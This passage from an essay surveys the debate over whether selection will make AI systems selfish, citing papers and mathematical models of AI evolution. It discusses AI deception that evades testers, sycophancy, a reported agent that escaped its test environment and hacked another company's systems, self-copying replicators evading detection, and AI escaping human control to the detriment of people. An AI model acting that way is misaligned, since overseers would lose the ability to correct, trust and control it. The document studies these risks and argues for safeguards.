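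These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety. However, an air crash is hard to hide and kills the airline's own customers, and both industries have strict regulators. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also differs because it has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and because its engineers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes. Their experiments sometimes went wrong and produced poisonous potatoes, but the breeders were still selecting deliberately, and the potatoes did not evolve to spread at the breeders' expense.

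This shows that a breeder's ignorance does not make selection blind, but it does make the breeder more likely to select something unwanted, particularly if the fault pleases the buyer. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, is the clearest example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), mentions it as evidence of domestication, since companies have made their systems obliging to the point of annoyance. Hendrycks cites it as a trait that spreads by exploiting people's errors, because users who reward answers that seem right to them also reward false answers that match their beliefs. Both descriptions are accurate, since users are doing the selecting and what they select may harm them.

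Selection for user approval can favour a less accurate system. Suppose one system answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and users approve of all its correct answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 92 per cent. A second system is right only 80 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers are more agreeable, and users approve of 70 per cent of them along with all its correct ones. Its approval rate is 94 per cent, although it is wrong twice as often. If each system spread in proportion to its approval rate, the second would need about 214 rounds of copying to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. A developer who always kept the version with the highest approval would choose it in the first round. Selection by a developer can therefore go wrong faster than selection in the wild, but a developer who checks the answers against the facts can also correct the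 mistake at once.

### Could breeding reward deception?

Deception is a more serious problem for the domestication analogy. A dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for, but a sufficiently capable AI system might understand how people were choosing between systems and hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no convincing reason to expect this.

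The charge of circularity is fair if deception means a plan to protect one's own interests. But a system can mislead its testers without a plan. In the Z80 arithmetic experiment, some programs skipped their copying code only while the computer was testing them. They had no intentions, but the test measured behaviour slightly different from their behaviour elsewhere.

Boudry argues that companies retrain their models when they find deceptive behaviour, so deception lowers a model's fitness. This applies only to the deception they find. If testers catch nine out of ten deceptive variants, the survivors are those the test is worst at detecting. Whether such variants accumulate depends on whether the undetected behaviour is heritable and makes developers more likely to build on the model. Nobody has yet measured this for successive commercial models.

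In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry also doubts that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth benefits from misleading markings because moths with better markings leave more offspring. A language model that writes something deceptive in a test usually gains nothing comparable. It has learned from human writing, in which characters lie in certain situations, and it continues the story in the same way. In Boudry's view, such systems have narrow, programmed "goals" but not the lasting drives of an evolved animal, and they do nothing until someone gives them a task.

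One reader of that essay replied with an incident in which, by the reader's account, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, with nobody directing it for a whole weekend. The reader argued that a system can act against people's wishes simply by being very good at pursuing an assigned goal. This is a strong objection to taking comfort from AI systems' lack of animal-like drives. It suggests that a domesticated system could escape its breeder's control without first evolving a desire to escape, though it does not show that selection produced the behaviour.

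### How breeding might give way to selection in the wild

In *Evolvable AI*, which PNAS published on 20 April 2026, Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They concede that catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario than in the ecosystem scenario, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. But they fear that the breeder scenario will turn into the ecosystem scenario.

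AI systems could improve much faster than organisms do. They can inherit what earlier versions learned, and a language model can search for the code it needs instead of relying on chance mutations. Lineages can also exchange parts. For instance, developers can add the same adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, to many models of the same type. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria, which can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking in a gene that evolved in a different lineage.

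Boudry and Friederich expect the exchange of parts to weaken natural selection, because a successful system's features soon spread to its competitors. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because exchange weakens selection among whole systems, but the parts can become the replicators. A resistance gene spreads through many kinds of bacteria because it is useful in all of them. An adapter could spread through many AI models in the same way, and whether that is dangerous would depend on what the adapter does.

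The second reason concerns the traits people select for. Breeders selected cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, and neither trait helped the cow or the maize to escape. But developers select AI systems for intelligence, and human control depends largely on people being more intelligent than the things they control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, treats this as central to the argument. It adds that an organism can manipulate another without being more intelligent, as the rabies virus does when it alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

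Boudry replies that people have been breeding better chess computers for decades. These programs now play far better than any human, and they are as easy to switch off as ever. He is right that skill does not make a system try to escape. But a chess program learns only chess, whereas developers now train agents to write code and operate computers, skills a system would need to copy itself. The release's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what such systems could do than about what they would try to do.

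Müller and colleagues' third reason is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can change an open-weight model. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals for the versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops never had a central breeding programme either. Thousands of farmers made their own choices, and he argues that a similar variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction. He compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which companies made addictive to earn money, and argues that people's intentions explain that harm better than blind evolution does.

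Having many breeders makes a single outcome less likely, but it also means that the most careless breeder can release something all the others have rejected. One release might be enough to spread a trait such as the ability to self-copy without permission.

### What happens if control is imperfect?

According to the release, any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of evolving AI systems will favour those that can escape. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in this way. To see how quickly this can happen, suppose that a million AI replicators are running on hijacked computers, and 100 of them carry a heritable change that helps them avoid detection. Defenders then remove 99.9 per cent of the ordinary replicators but only half of the evasive ones. That leaves about 1,000 ordinary replicators and 50 evasive ones, raising the evasive share from 0.01 per cent to nearly 5 per cent.

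If the population grows back to a million with the same mix and the defenders repeat the operation, about 950 ordinary replicators and 24,000 evasive ones survive. The first operation removes almost everything, but the second is far less effective because the first has changed the population. This happens only if evasive variants exist, their offspring inherit the trait, and the population has time to recover. Defenders could prevent it by finding a new detection method before the population recovers.

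Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and thinks AI systems probably will go feral one day, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race with no permanent winner. Computer viruses have been evading antivirus software for decades, and defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. He notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. He would use well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

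The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI replicators depend on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a replicator that could maintain its own machines would not face that limit. According to the release, AI systems and people need some of the same resources, and an efficient replicator would eventually take resources that people need to survive. *Evolvable AI* gives cyanobacteria as a precedent. These microbes were not parasites and intended no harm, but they filled the atmosphere with oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

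Another reader of Boudry's essay supported him by pointing out that feral dogs still differ from wolves. They may be more aggressive than pets, but they wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherited traits that people had selected. AI systems that escaped would also start out with the habits their developers had trained into them. Those habits would help at first, but if less docile variants copied themselves more, each generation would keep fewer of them.

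Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They propose that a human should have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself, that developers should record and review the origins of adapters and merged models, and that regular testing should put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. Complete control would be hard to achieve, as their own arguments show, because people all over the world already have copies of open-weight models. Partial control could still be worthwhile. Preventing the release of most self-copying systems would leave fewer lineages in which an evasive variant could arise, even if it could not stop the systems that got out from evolving.

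### A new kind of individual?

*Evolvable AI* also suggests that AI might bring about a major transition in evolution, a rare change in which life acquires new forms of heredity or new kinds of individual. The origin of multicellular animals was one such transition. Müller and colleagues do not claim that AI has already caused another. People still maintain the machines that AI systems run on, and companies' deployment rules limit how far the systems can evolve. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, writing in The Conversation, thinks that the trends the paper describes, such as growing complexity and teams of cooperating agents, also occur in ordinary evolution and are not yet evidence of a major transition.

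The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed a different route, in which humans and AI become parts of one individual and selection acts on that individual as a whole. He has since developed the idea with Michael Hochberg. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), AI devices would have to affect how many children their owners had, and parents would have to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Each family line would then pass on its AI along with its genes.

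An AI system that could spread only from its owner to the owner's children would share an evolutionary interest with its owner, making it much less threatening than a replicator that competed with people. But selection would still favour AI systems whose advice led to more children, even if it made the parents miserable. The shared interest would also break down if the AI could copy itself to strangers' devices, because a successful AI could then spread through a population in days, while a human generation takes decades.

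### Facts and precautions

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger was. Their reply in July 2026 begins with the precautionary principle. The principle, as adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because some experts think human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

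Boudry answers that caution can also cause deaths. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. He allows that a special rule for catastrophes might be reasonable, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to judge whether AI systems will develop drives of their own.

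Better evidence could settle the factual part of this dispute. Researchers could find out whether deceptive traits persist from one model to the next, whether more capable systems are harder to control, and how close self-copying systems are to surviving outside a laboratory. On the last question, Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which AI systems broke into other machines to copy themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities.

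The rest of the dispute is about how to act while the evidence is incomplete. Suppose that a regulation would reduce the total benefits of AI by 1 per cent and lower the chance of a catastrophic collapse of society from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The regulation would be worth having if the collapse were more than ten times as bad as AI's total benefits are good. People who accept these numbers could still disagree about the regulation because they differ over how bad the collapse would be. Others might reject the numbers, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

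In practice, the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but he has not endorsed central control over the reproduction of all AI systems, which could also restrict the ordinary sharing and modification of models.

Regulators would need a way to tell which systems such rules should cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose assessing five properties:

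- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging its components;
- whether rewards, popularity, market success or the ability to evade controls affect which variants survive;
- whether it can reach the outside world through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

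Proposed rules would require developers of powerful agents to record what each prompt, memory, adapter and merged model was derived from. Developers would also have to meet fixed requirements before release. For example, they would have to prevent an agent from obtaining cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision, be able to revoke each variant, and show that each variant still shuts down when circumstances change.

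The proposal covers the whole system around a model, where most heritable differences between agents now arise. But its conditions are mostly prohibitions, and the letter does not specify how strong selection would have to be to become a concern. The records of descent could help answer that if they also included the number of copies each variant left. Regulators could then see whether variants that evade controls were becoming more common, and act while those variants were still rare.

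## What do mathematical models of AI evolution show?

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about which AI systems competition will favour, and verbal argument alone can't settle what happens when several pressures act at once. Two 2026 studies use mathematical models of simplified populations to examine this. Harris, at University College London's institute of neurology, studies what happens when AI systems design their own successors. Lo and Zhao, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study when selection will favour AI systems that help people to their own disadvantage. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in either model, so neither can serve as a forecast, but both are useful for finding out which conditions an outcome depends on.

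### Programs that design their successors

Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI system that designs its successor could deliberately produce something with little in common with itself. Harris therefore places programs on an endless tree, with the first program at the root and branches leading from each program to the successors it might design. No branch leads back to an earlier design. This is a simplification, but the number of different programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

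Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors. People cannot change these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. In every generation, a program leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness, and its design probabilities determine what those offspring are.

A program that people favour today can still lose to one that designs better successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of only 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. B's lineage is the larger one by the fifth generation, and about 120 times as large as A's after 20 generations.

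Harris measures this kind of success with the lineage exponent, the factor by which a lineage grows per generation, averaged over the long run. Harris multiplies together the average fitness of the lineage's members in each of s generations, then takes the s-th root of the product. The exponent is the value this root approaches as s increases. A's exponent is 1.1 and B's is 1.5, because A's one good generation doesn't affect the long-run average. The average across generations is geometric. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2, not 2.5.

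A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. It can be lower, and Harris calls the result winnowing. In one of his examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, and the first step changes fitness by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on. A lineage that starts with an upward step can approach but never reach a fitness of 2, while one that starts with a downward step can never exceed 1, so the first eventually crowds out the second. The same thing happens at each later step, so an early design mistake can doom a lineage long before the difference in numbers becomes obvious.

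### Fitness need not rise

Selection does not guarantee improvement in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness falls towards zero because selection has no alternatives to act on. In the Price equation, the whole decline would appear in the transmission term. Harris points out that a less fit design might be a necessary step towards a much better one, which could explain why a capable AI system would keep designing worse successors for a time.

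He looks for conditions that rule out such a decline. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness that any descendant can reach is 2, this guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least 0.2, so the population could still shrink by four-fifths per generation. Average fitness can also rise and fall forever.

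The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more locked copies. Harris proves that if η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value.

The same numbers show why. With a highest reachable fitness of 2, some program with a fitness above 1.95 must eventually appear, and its locked copies then multiply by more than 1.95 in every generation. Now consider the whole population except for locked copies with a fitness above 1.9:

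- Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less also multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with a higher fitness can multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. The other offspring therefore amount to at most 1.8 per parent.

This part of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.9, so the locked copies above 1.9 take over. The argument works for any threshold just below 2, which means average fitness must approach 2.

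The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. In this example, the best locked copies might gain on the rest by only about 2.6 per cent per generation, and the population might take far longer to produce the design they copy. The highest reachable fitness is also the highest only among designs that the first program's descendants would eventually produce, so people might know of a better design that never appears in this process.

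Locked copies, which replicate themselves exactly, eventually make up almost the entire population, even though the process began with programs redesigning their successors. Newer locked lines can keep displacing older ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of earlier agents had a partly similar role. In Harris's model, a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, but in practice a locked program could lose its value because people may want different things from AI systems in ten years.

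The upper limit on fitness matters too. Without one, each generation could contain a new program so fit that its offspring outnumber all earlier programs, even if most of those offspring are useless. Average fitness would keep rising while a large part of the population had a fitness of zero.

### When deception adds to fitness

The highest fitness is a good outcome only if fitness reflects what people want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving their evaluators, and assumes that the two traits evolve independently.

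Suppose an honest program has a capability of 8, and a deceptive one has a capability of 7 but gains 2 from deception. Their fitnesses are 8 and 9. If their offspring inherit these traits unchanged, the deceptive lineage grows relative to the honest one by a factor of 9/8 per generation, or about 10 over 20 generations. Since the traits evolve independently, a program with a capability of 8 and a deception score of 2 could appear later, and its fitness of 10 would beat both. Under η-locking with an upper limit on fitness, Harris proves that the population's capability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values.

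This result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception always increases fitness. Deception can lower fitness if evaluators sometimes catch deceptive programs and cut off their computing power. In the example, the deceptive program's expected fitness falls below 8 if evaluators catch it more than one time in nine. Boudry's claim that deception lowers fitness is therefore compatible with Harris's theorem, and the dispute is over how often evaluators catch deception.

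Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. He acknowledges that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour the ability to fool people. This would help more with tasks whose results a computer can check than with tasks such as giving good advice, which tests measure poorly.

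Even if fitness and usefulness match on average, a few programs can still do great harm. If one program in a million is catastrophic, a population of ten million contains about ten. Harris shows that when the possible harm has no limit, expected usefulness can collapse even when almost every program has close to the highest fitness.

### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people always decide which programs multiply. Lo and Zhao also consider what happens as AI systems come to depend less on people. The individual in their model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a company's family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts about three months to a year.

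In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance takes one of two actions in each cycle. It either uses all its resources to get more copies of itself made (the self-directed action) or uses some of them to provide a service to people (the aligned action). Helping people may make them richer and better able to support AI, but every lineage shares that benefit, even those that did not help, so helpful lineages need some advantage of their own to compete.

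Helpful systems can gain an advantage after a shared failure. Instances in a lineage depend on the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault or power shortage can disable all of them. If people then restore helpful systems first, helping works like insurance against such failures. The table gives an invented example in which a failure occurs in one period out of five.

| | Helpful lineage | Self-directed lineage |
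|---|---|---|
| Growth factor in a normal period | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Growth over four normal periods | 2.07 | 3.84 |
| Growth factor in a failure | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Growth over all five periods | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| The same, if a failure cuts both to 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.92 |

The helpful lineage grows by 66 per cent over five periods, while the self-directed one shrinks by 62 per cent. The self-directed lineage shrinks even though its average growth factor is higher, at 1.14 against 1.12, because growth compounds and one very bad period can wipe out the gains from several good ones. If people restore both lineages equally, the helpful lineage loses its advantage and the self-directed lineage wins. The self-directed lineage would also win if it kept more than about 43 per cent of its members after a failure, whether people restored them by mistake or the lineage restored them itself.

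A lineage can also mix the two kinds of behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains the benefit with a more extreme case. In 80 per cent of generations, only copies that pursue an assigned task leave offspring, and in the other 20 per cent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always pursues the task has the best chance of success, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the rule is the right choice. The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies pursue the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although a copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time on average.

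This result holds only if all the copies face the same conditions at the same time. It also depends on what the environment rewards. Brennan and colleagues note that a test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that ignore the rule altogether, and that these agents die out after moving to one that sometimes rewards conduct.

### Two thresholds

In Lo and Zhao's model, the fastest-growing mixture depends mainly on four quantities. The chance of a shared failure in a given cycle is p. Helping costs a fraction c of an instance's resources. People restore helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The last quantity, k, is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. If people offer restoration but no other reward, and s is above one half,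 the share of helpful actions that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1).

Selection favours never helping if the formula gives a negative number, and always helping if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second reflects the protection self-directed instances get through people's mistakes, and the third reflects the protection the lineage provides for itself.

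With a failure rate of 2 per cent and a cost of 10 per cent, selection favours helping in 20 per cent of cases if targeting is perfect and the lineage cannot restore itself. The share falls to about 15 per cent if targeting is 95 per cent accurate, and to about 4 per cent if the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can.

Setting the formula to zero gives the two thresholds. The next table shows them for a cost of 10 per cent. Each threshold assumes that the other condition is ideal.

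| Chance of a shared failure per cycle | Largest share of helpful actions | Targeting accuracy must exceed | Self-restoration must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% of human capacity |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 10% | 100% | 66% | 111% |

Making AI systems more reliable therefore has an unwelcome side effect in this model, because systems that fail together less often also gain less from people's goodwill.

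Rewards in normal times can remove this problem. If targeting is 95 per cent accurate and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, a reward worth slightly more than 11 per cent makes constant helping advantageous, however rare failures are. People could provide such a reward by giving useful systems more hardware or money, as customers already do when they pay for a product. The reward works only if people can tell which systems are really useful.

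### How the conditions can erode

Selection can weaken AI systems' dependence on people in two ways. The first is by favouring lineages that invest in restoring themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection switches abruptly from favouring help for people to favouring self-restoration once self-restoration becomes productive enough. Suppose that devoting a given amount of resources to helping people yields nine units of restoration. Selection favours helping as long as the same amount devoted to self-restoration yields less than nine. Once it yields more, selection favours lineages that stop helping people and put all the resources they use for protection into self-restoration.

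Second, a growing AI population can outgrow people's capacity to restore it. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances after each failure, every doubling of the population halves the human help available per instance. A lineage whose own capacity starts at 6 per cent of the human capacity per instance would therefore reach 24 per cent after two doublings, even if its technology did not improve. That is above the 20 per cent limit for a failure rate of 2 per cent. The loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help.

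Targeting can also decline, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao treat careful and indiscriminate people as two heritable types. If both types benefit equally, indiscriminate people, who avoid the effort, have more descendants and targeting disappears. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it to make AI systems helpful.

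This is the least convincing part of the model. People can change their behaviour within a lifetime, and governments can tax everyone to pay for inspections, so targeting doesn't have to spread through differences in birth rates. The underlying problem is still real, because a company that carefully evaluates its AI suppliers bears costs that its competitors avoid.

### Enough help for people to survive

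Selection can favour some helpful behaviour, but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful actions raise human population growth, that self-directed actions lower it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If the two kinds of action have equal and opposite effects that grow without limit, at least half of all actions must be helpful for people to survive. With a failure rate of 2 per cent and a penalty of 10 per cent, restoration alone would keep at most 20 per cent of actions helpful.

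In the model, AI systems that depend completely on people to restore them can't drive people to extinction. As the human population declines, so does its capacity to restore AI systems, and each failure then destroys more of the AI population. This reduces the harm to people, and they recover.

AI that can recover and grow unaided has no such limit, and chance can then decide the outcome. In 52 per cent of one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure continued human growth. Lo and Zhao compare two of these runs. In one, five shared failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build their own capacity. The other had only one shared failure in that generation, and the human population went into permanent decline.

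Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from broad ranges to see how often selection would favour enough helpful behaviour. It did so in 2.4 per cent of cases when people offered only restoration, and in 36.4 per cent when they added a reward worth a fifth of an instance's normal output. The ranges were chosen for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities of human survival, but the gap suggests that rewarding helpful systems in normal times matters much more than restoring them after rare failures.

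### Penalties and their side effects

As long as people control deployment, if they judge a system to be self-directed, they can punish it by letting it make fewer copies. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system: one that ignores the rules, one that complies, one that spends resources to look compliant, and one that spends resources to replicate outside human control.

Suppose that complying reduces a system's copies by 10 per cent, only looking compliant by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent, and that evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Compliant systems then keep the most copies only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a punished system's copies. Below that range, systems that ignore the rules keep more. Above it, wrongful punishment leaves compliant systems with fewer copies than those that only look compliant. With a 90 per cent penalty, for example, compliant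 systems keep an average of 82 per cent of their copies, while those that only look compliant keep 85 per cent. Lo and Zhao assume that systems that only look compliant are never punished, so the upper limit comes entirely from evaluators wrongly punishing compliant systems. Reducing those errors would make strong penalties safer.

Compliance may not last once the penalties end. If people then treat all systems alike and helping reduces the number of copies a system makes by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value after 50 cycles, roughly one human generation.

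### Searching faster for the wrong thing

Policies in the coevolution model stay fixed from one generation to the next, whereas Harris's programs redesign their successors. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), studies cases between these two. It compares how quickly populations adapt to a change in the environment through Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. In agent-directed evolution, individuals create several variants of themselves, evaluate them, and continue from the best one.

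If learning works well enough, agents adapt fastest under agent-directed evolution and slowest under Darwinian evolution. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, though the gain levels off on hard problems. If the evaluation selects for the wrong behaviour, testing more variants only gets agents to that behaviour sooner.

In the earlier example, the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time. If a faulty evaluator puts the figure at 95 per cent, agents that learn from it will soon pursue the task 95 per cent of the time. A lineage that keeps pursuing it 80 per cent of the time grows about 15 per cent faster per generation in the long run. If that lineage starts as one in a thousand of the population, it will typically need about 50 generations to reach half. Selection on real outcomes can thus correct an error that self-improvement made worse, but only if a better-behaved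 lineage still exists, and much damage could occur in the meantime.

### What the models agree on and assume

In both models, a lineage's long-run success depends on growth multiplied over many generations, so the fastest copier at any one moment can lose. Whether selection makes AI systems selfish or helpful depends on what gets a lineage copied more, and neither model supports a general rule either way. In both, errors in human judgement can also favour systems that only appear good.

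The models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao differ most over who controls copying. In Harris's model, people always control it, so the model cannot show what happens after AI systems escape that control. Lo and Zhao allow human control to end, and most of their bleaker results depend on AI systems being able to recover and multiply without people.

Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of designs. Developers already merge models and share adapters, so a deceptive component or a safety improvement could spread across lineages. In his model, a program's fitness doesn't depend on what else is in the population, which rules out the kind of competition in which hoarders displaced sharers. A design can also persist at any share of the population, however small, whereas a real company might cancel its most promising project for lack of money.

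Lo and Zhao's insurance argument depends on instances choosing their actions independently, so that one lineage can contain both kinds of behaviour. They also analyse lineages whose instances all act alike in each cycle, and find that selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. In this case, with a failure rate of 2 per cent, a cost of 10 per cent and perfect targeting, the self-restoration limit falls from 20 per cent of human capacity to about 0.6 per cent. Copies of the same model often respond to a situation in similar ways, so this case may be more realistic for some systems.

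Most of their results also describe populations that have already settled on the fastest-growing policy. In their simulations of what happens after human control ends, the typical time to approach that policy ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. Faster development cycles would shorten this, but people would still have many chances to change the rewards in that time.

The failure rate is one of the most important unknowns. Lo and Zhao found no recorded events that fit their definition of a shared failure, which eliminates every instance except those that people restore. Companies could start to collect this data by recording each outage that disables a whole family of models, how the systems came back, and how much of the recovery work people had to do.

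## Would self-propagation win in the long run whatever people want?

Some writers argue that selection will lead AI systems to promote their own spread, and that unknowns such as the failure rate in Lo and Zhao's model affect only how long this takes. In their view, people may control copying for a time, but any control will eventually fail under selection.

Two different arguments lead to the conclusion that self-propagation would win in the long run whatever people want. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, and Ellen's mentor Forrest Landry argue from the physical needs of machines, while the British philosopher Nick Land argues from the goals of intelligent agents.

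### What machines need

Landry and Ellen call their argument substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes it as the theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually push artificial general intelligence towards expanding itself, and that this will in the long term make the Earth uninhabitable for living things. The argument concerns machinery that could keep itself going without people by running its own mines, chip factories and power stations. No such system exists, and Ellen does not expect one within the next few years.

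The argument has six steps:

1. Machine parts wear out, so the system has to keep making new ones.
2. The new parts differ slightly from the old, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. The system's code also changes as it learns.
3. Some of these differences affect the surroundings in ways that help the parts last longer or lead to more parts of the same kind.
4. Such differences become more common and accumulate.
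5. A controller can correct only the effects it can detect and predict, whereas selection acts on every effect, including those that nobody measures.
6. Machines and living things need different conditions, so the accumulated changes eventually kill people.

Landry and Ellen conclude that the only safe course is never to build such a system. In their view, a single AI with no rivals would not help, because even one AI is a changing population of parts and pieces of code.

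Ellen uses a parasite to explain how small variants could redirect a far more capable system. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled organism, infects rats and removes their fear of the smell of cats. Cats eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside the cats. It can do this without outwitting the rat because it alters behaviour the rat already had. Ellen expects variants inside an AI to reuse existing abilities in a similar way, but expects many of them to help the rest of the machinery multiply rather than harm it. Safeguards that restrain the machinery for people's benefit would then reduce its fitness, so selection would favour variants that weaken the safeguards.

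The third step requires heredity, because a difference can accumulate only if it alters something that later parts inherit, such as a design file, the code that runs the factory or the tools that make other tools. If a chip lasts longer because of a flaw in its material, the factory does not start making chips with the same flaw. The difference disappears with the chip, like the lengthened arm of von Neumann's machine. Ellen argues that parts do influence production in heritable ways, and that it would be absurd to assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever gains an advantage. That is reasonable, but the advantage could still be far too small to matter.

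The sixth step depends on the difference between hardware and bodies. Manufacturers melt silicon at about 1,400°C, and finished chips stay solid at temperatures and pressures that would kill a person. Human bodies need chemical reactions that work only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. The argument would not cover an AI made of something like living tissue, and *The convergent dynamic we missed* says that an AI built that way, down to its proteins and cells, would no longer be artificial.

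However, machines that can tolerate a condition don't necessarily need it. Factories already keep molten silicon inside a furnace while people work nearby at room temperature, and running computers need cooling, so machines would not obviously benefit from a hotter planet. Ellen replies that temperature is a misleading example because it is easy to measure and control, while machines would also need countless subtler conditions that no one could track. Machines might also displace people by using the same resources. Land covered in solar panels, for instance, can't grow wheat. This competition seems a more convincing danger than a mismatch in preferred temperatures, and it doesn't depend on machines and people having different needs.

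### How long would it take?

Even if every step of the argument is right, the process might be too slow to matter. One critic pointed out that people could also call human extinction inevitable because of the second law of thermodynamics, but would be wrong to leave out the timescale. The critic thought that selection among the parts of a careful superintelligence might have no measurable effect before the Sun dies.

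The time needed depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation. Suppose a heritable variant starts as one in a million of a large population of machine parts, and a generation lasts five years.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to reach half the population | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | About 700 |
| 1% | 1,390 | About 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | About 690,000 |
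| 0.0001% | 13.8 million | About 69 million |

These times are for one variant to spread. Remaking a planet would probably take many such changes, though several could spread at once.

Landry estimates that machinery of this kind would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that machines would evolve faster than organisms because they would start with working designs instead of evolving them from nothing, code can spread without anyone moving much matter, and factories might produce new hardware in days or months. With a generation of one month, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would reach half the population in about 116 years. With five-year generations, a variant would need an advantage of about 15 per cent to do so within 500 years. Nobody knows which figures are realistic, and Ellen says that calculating the actual rates is beyond his expertise.

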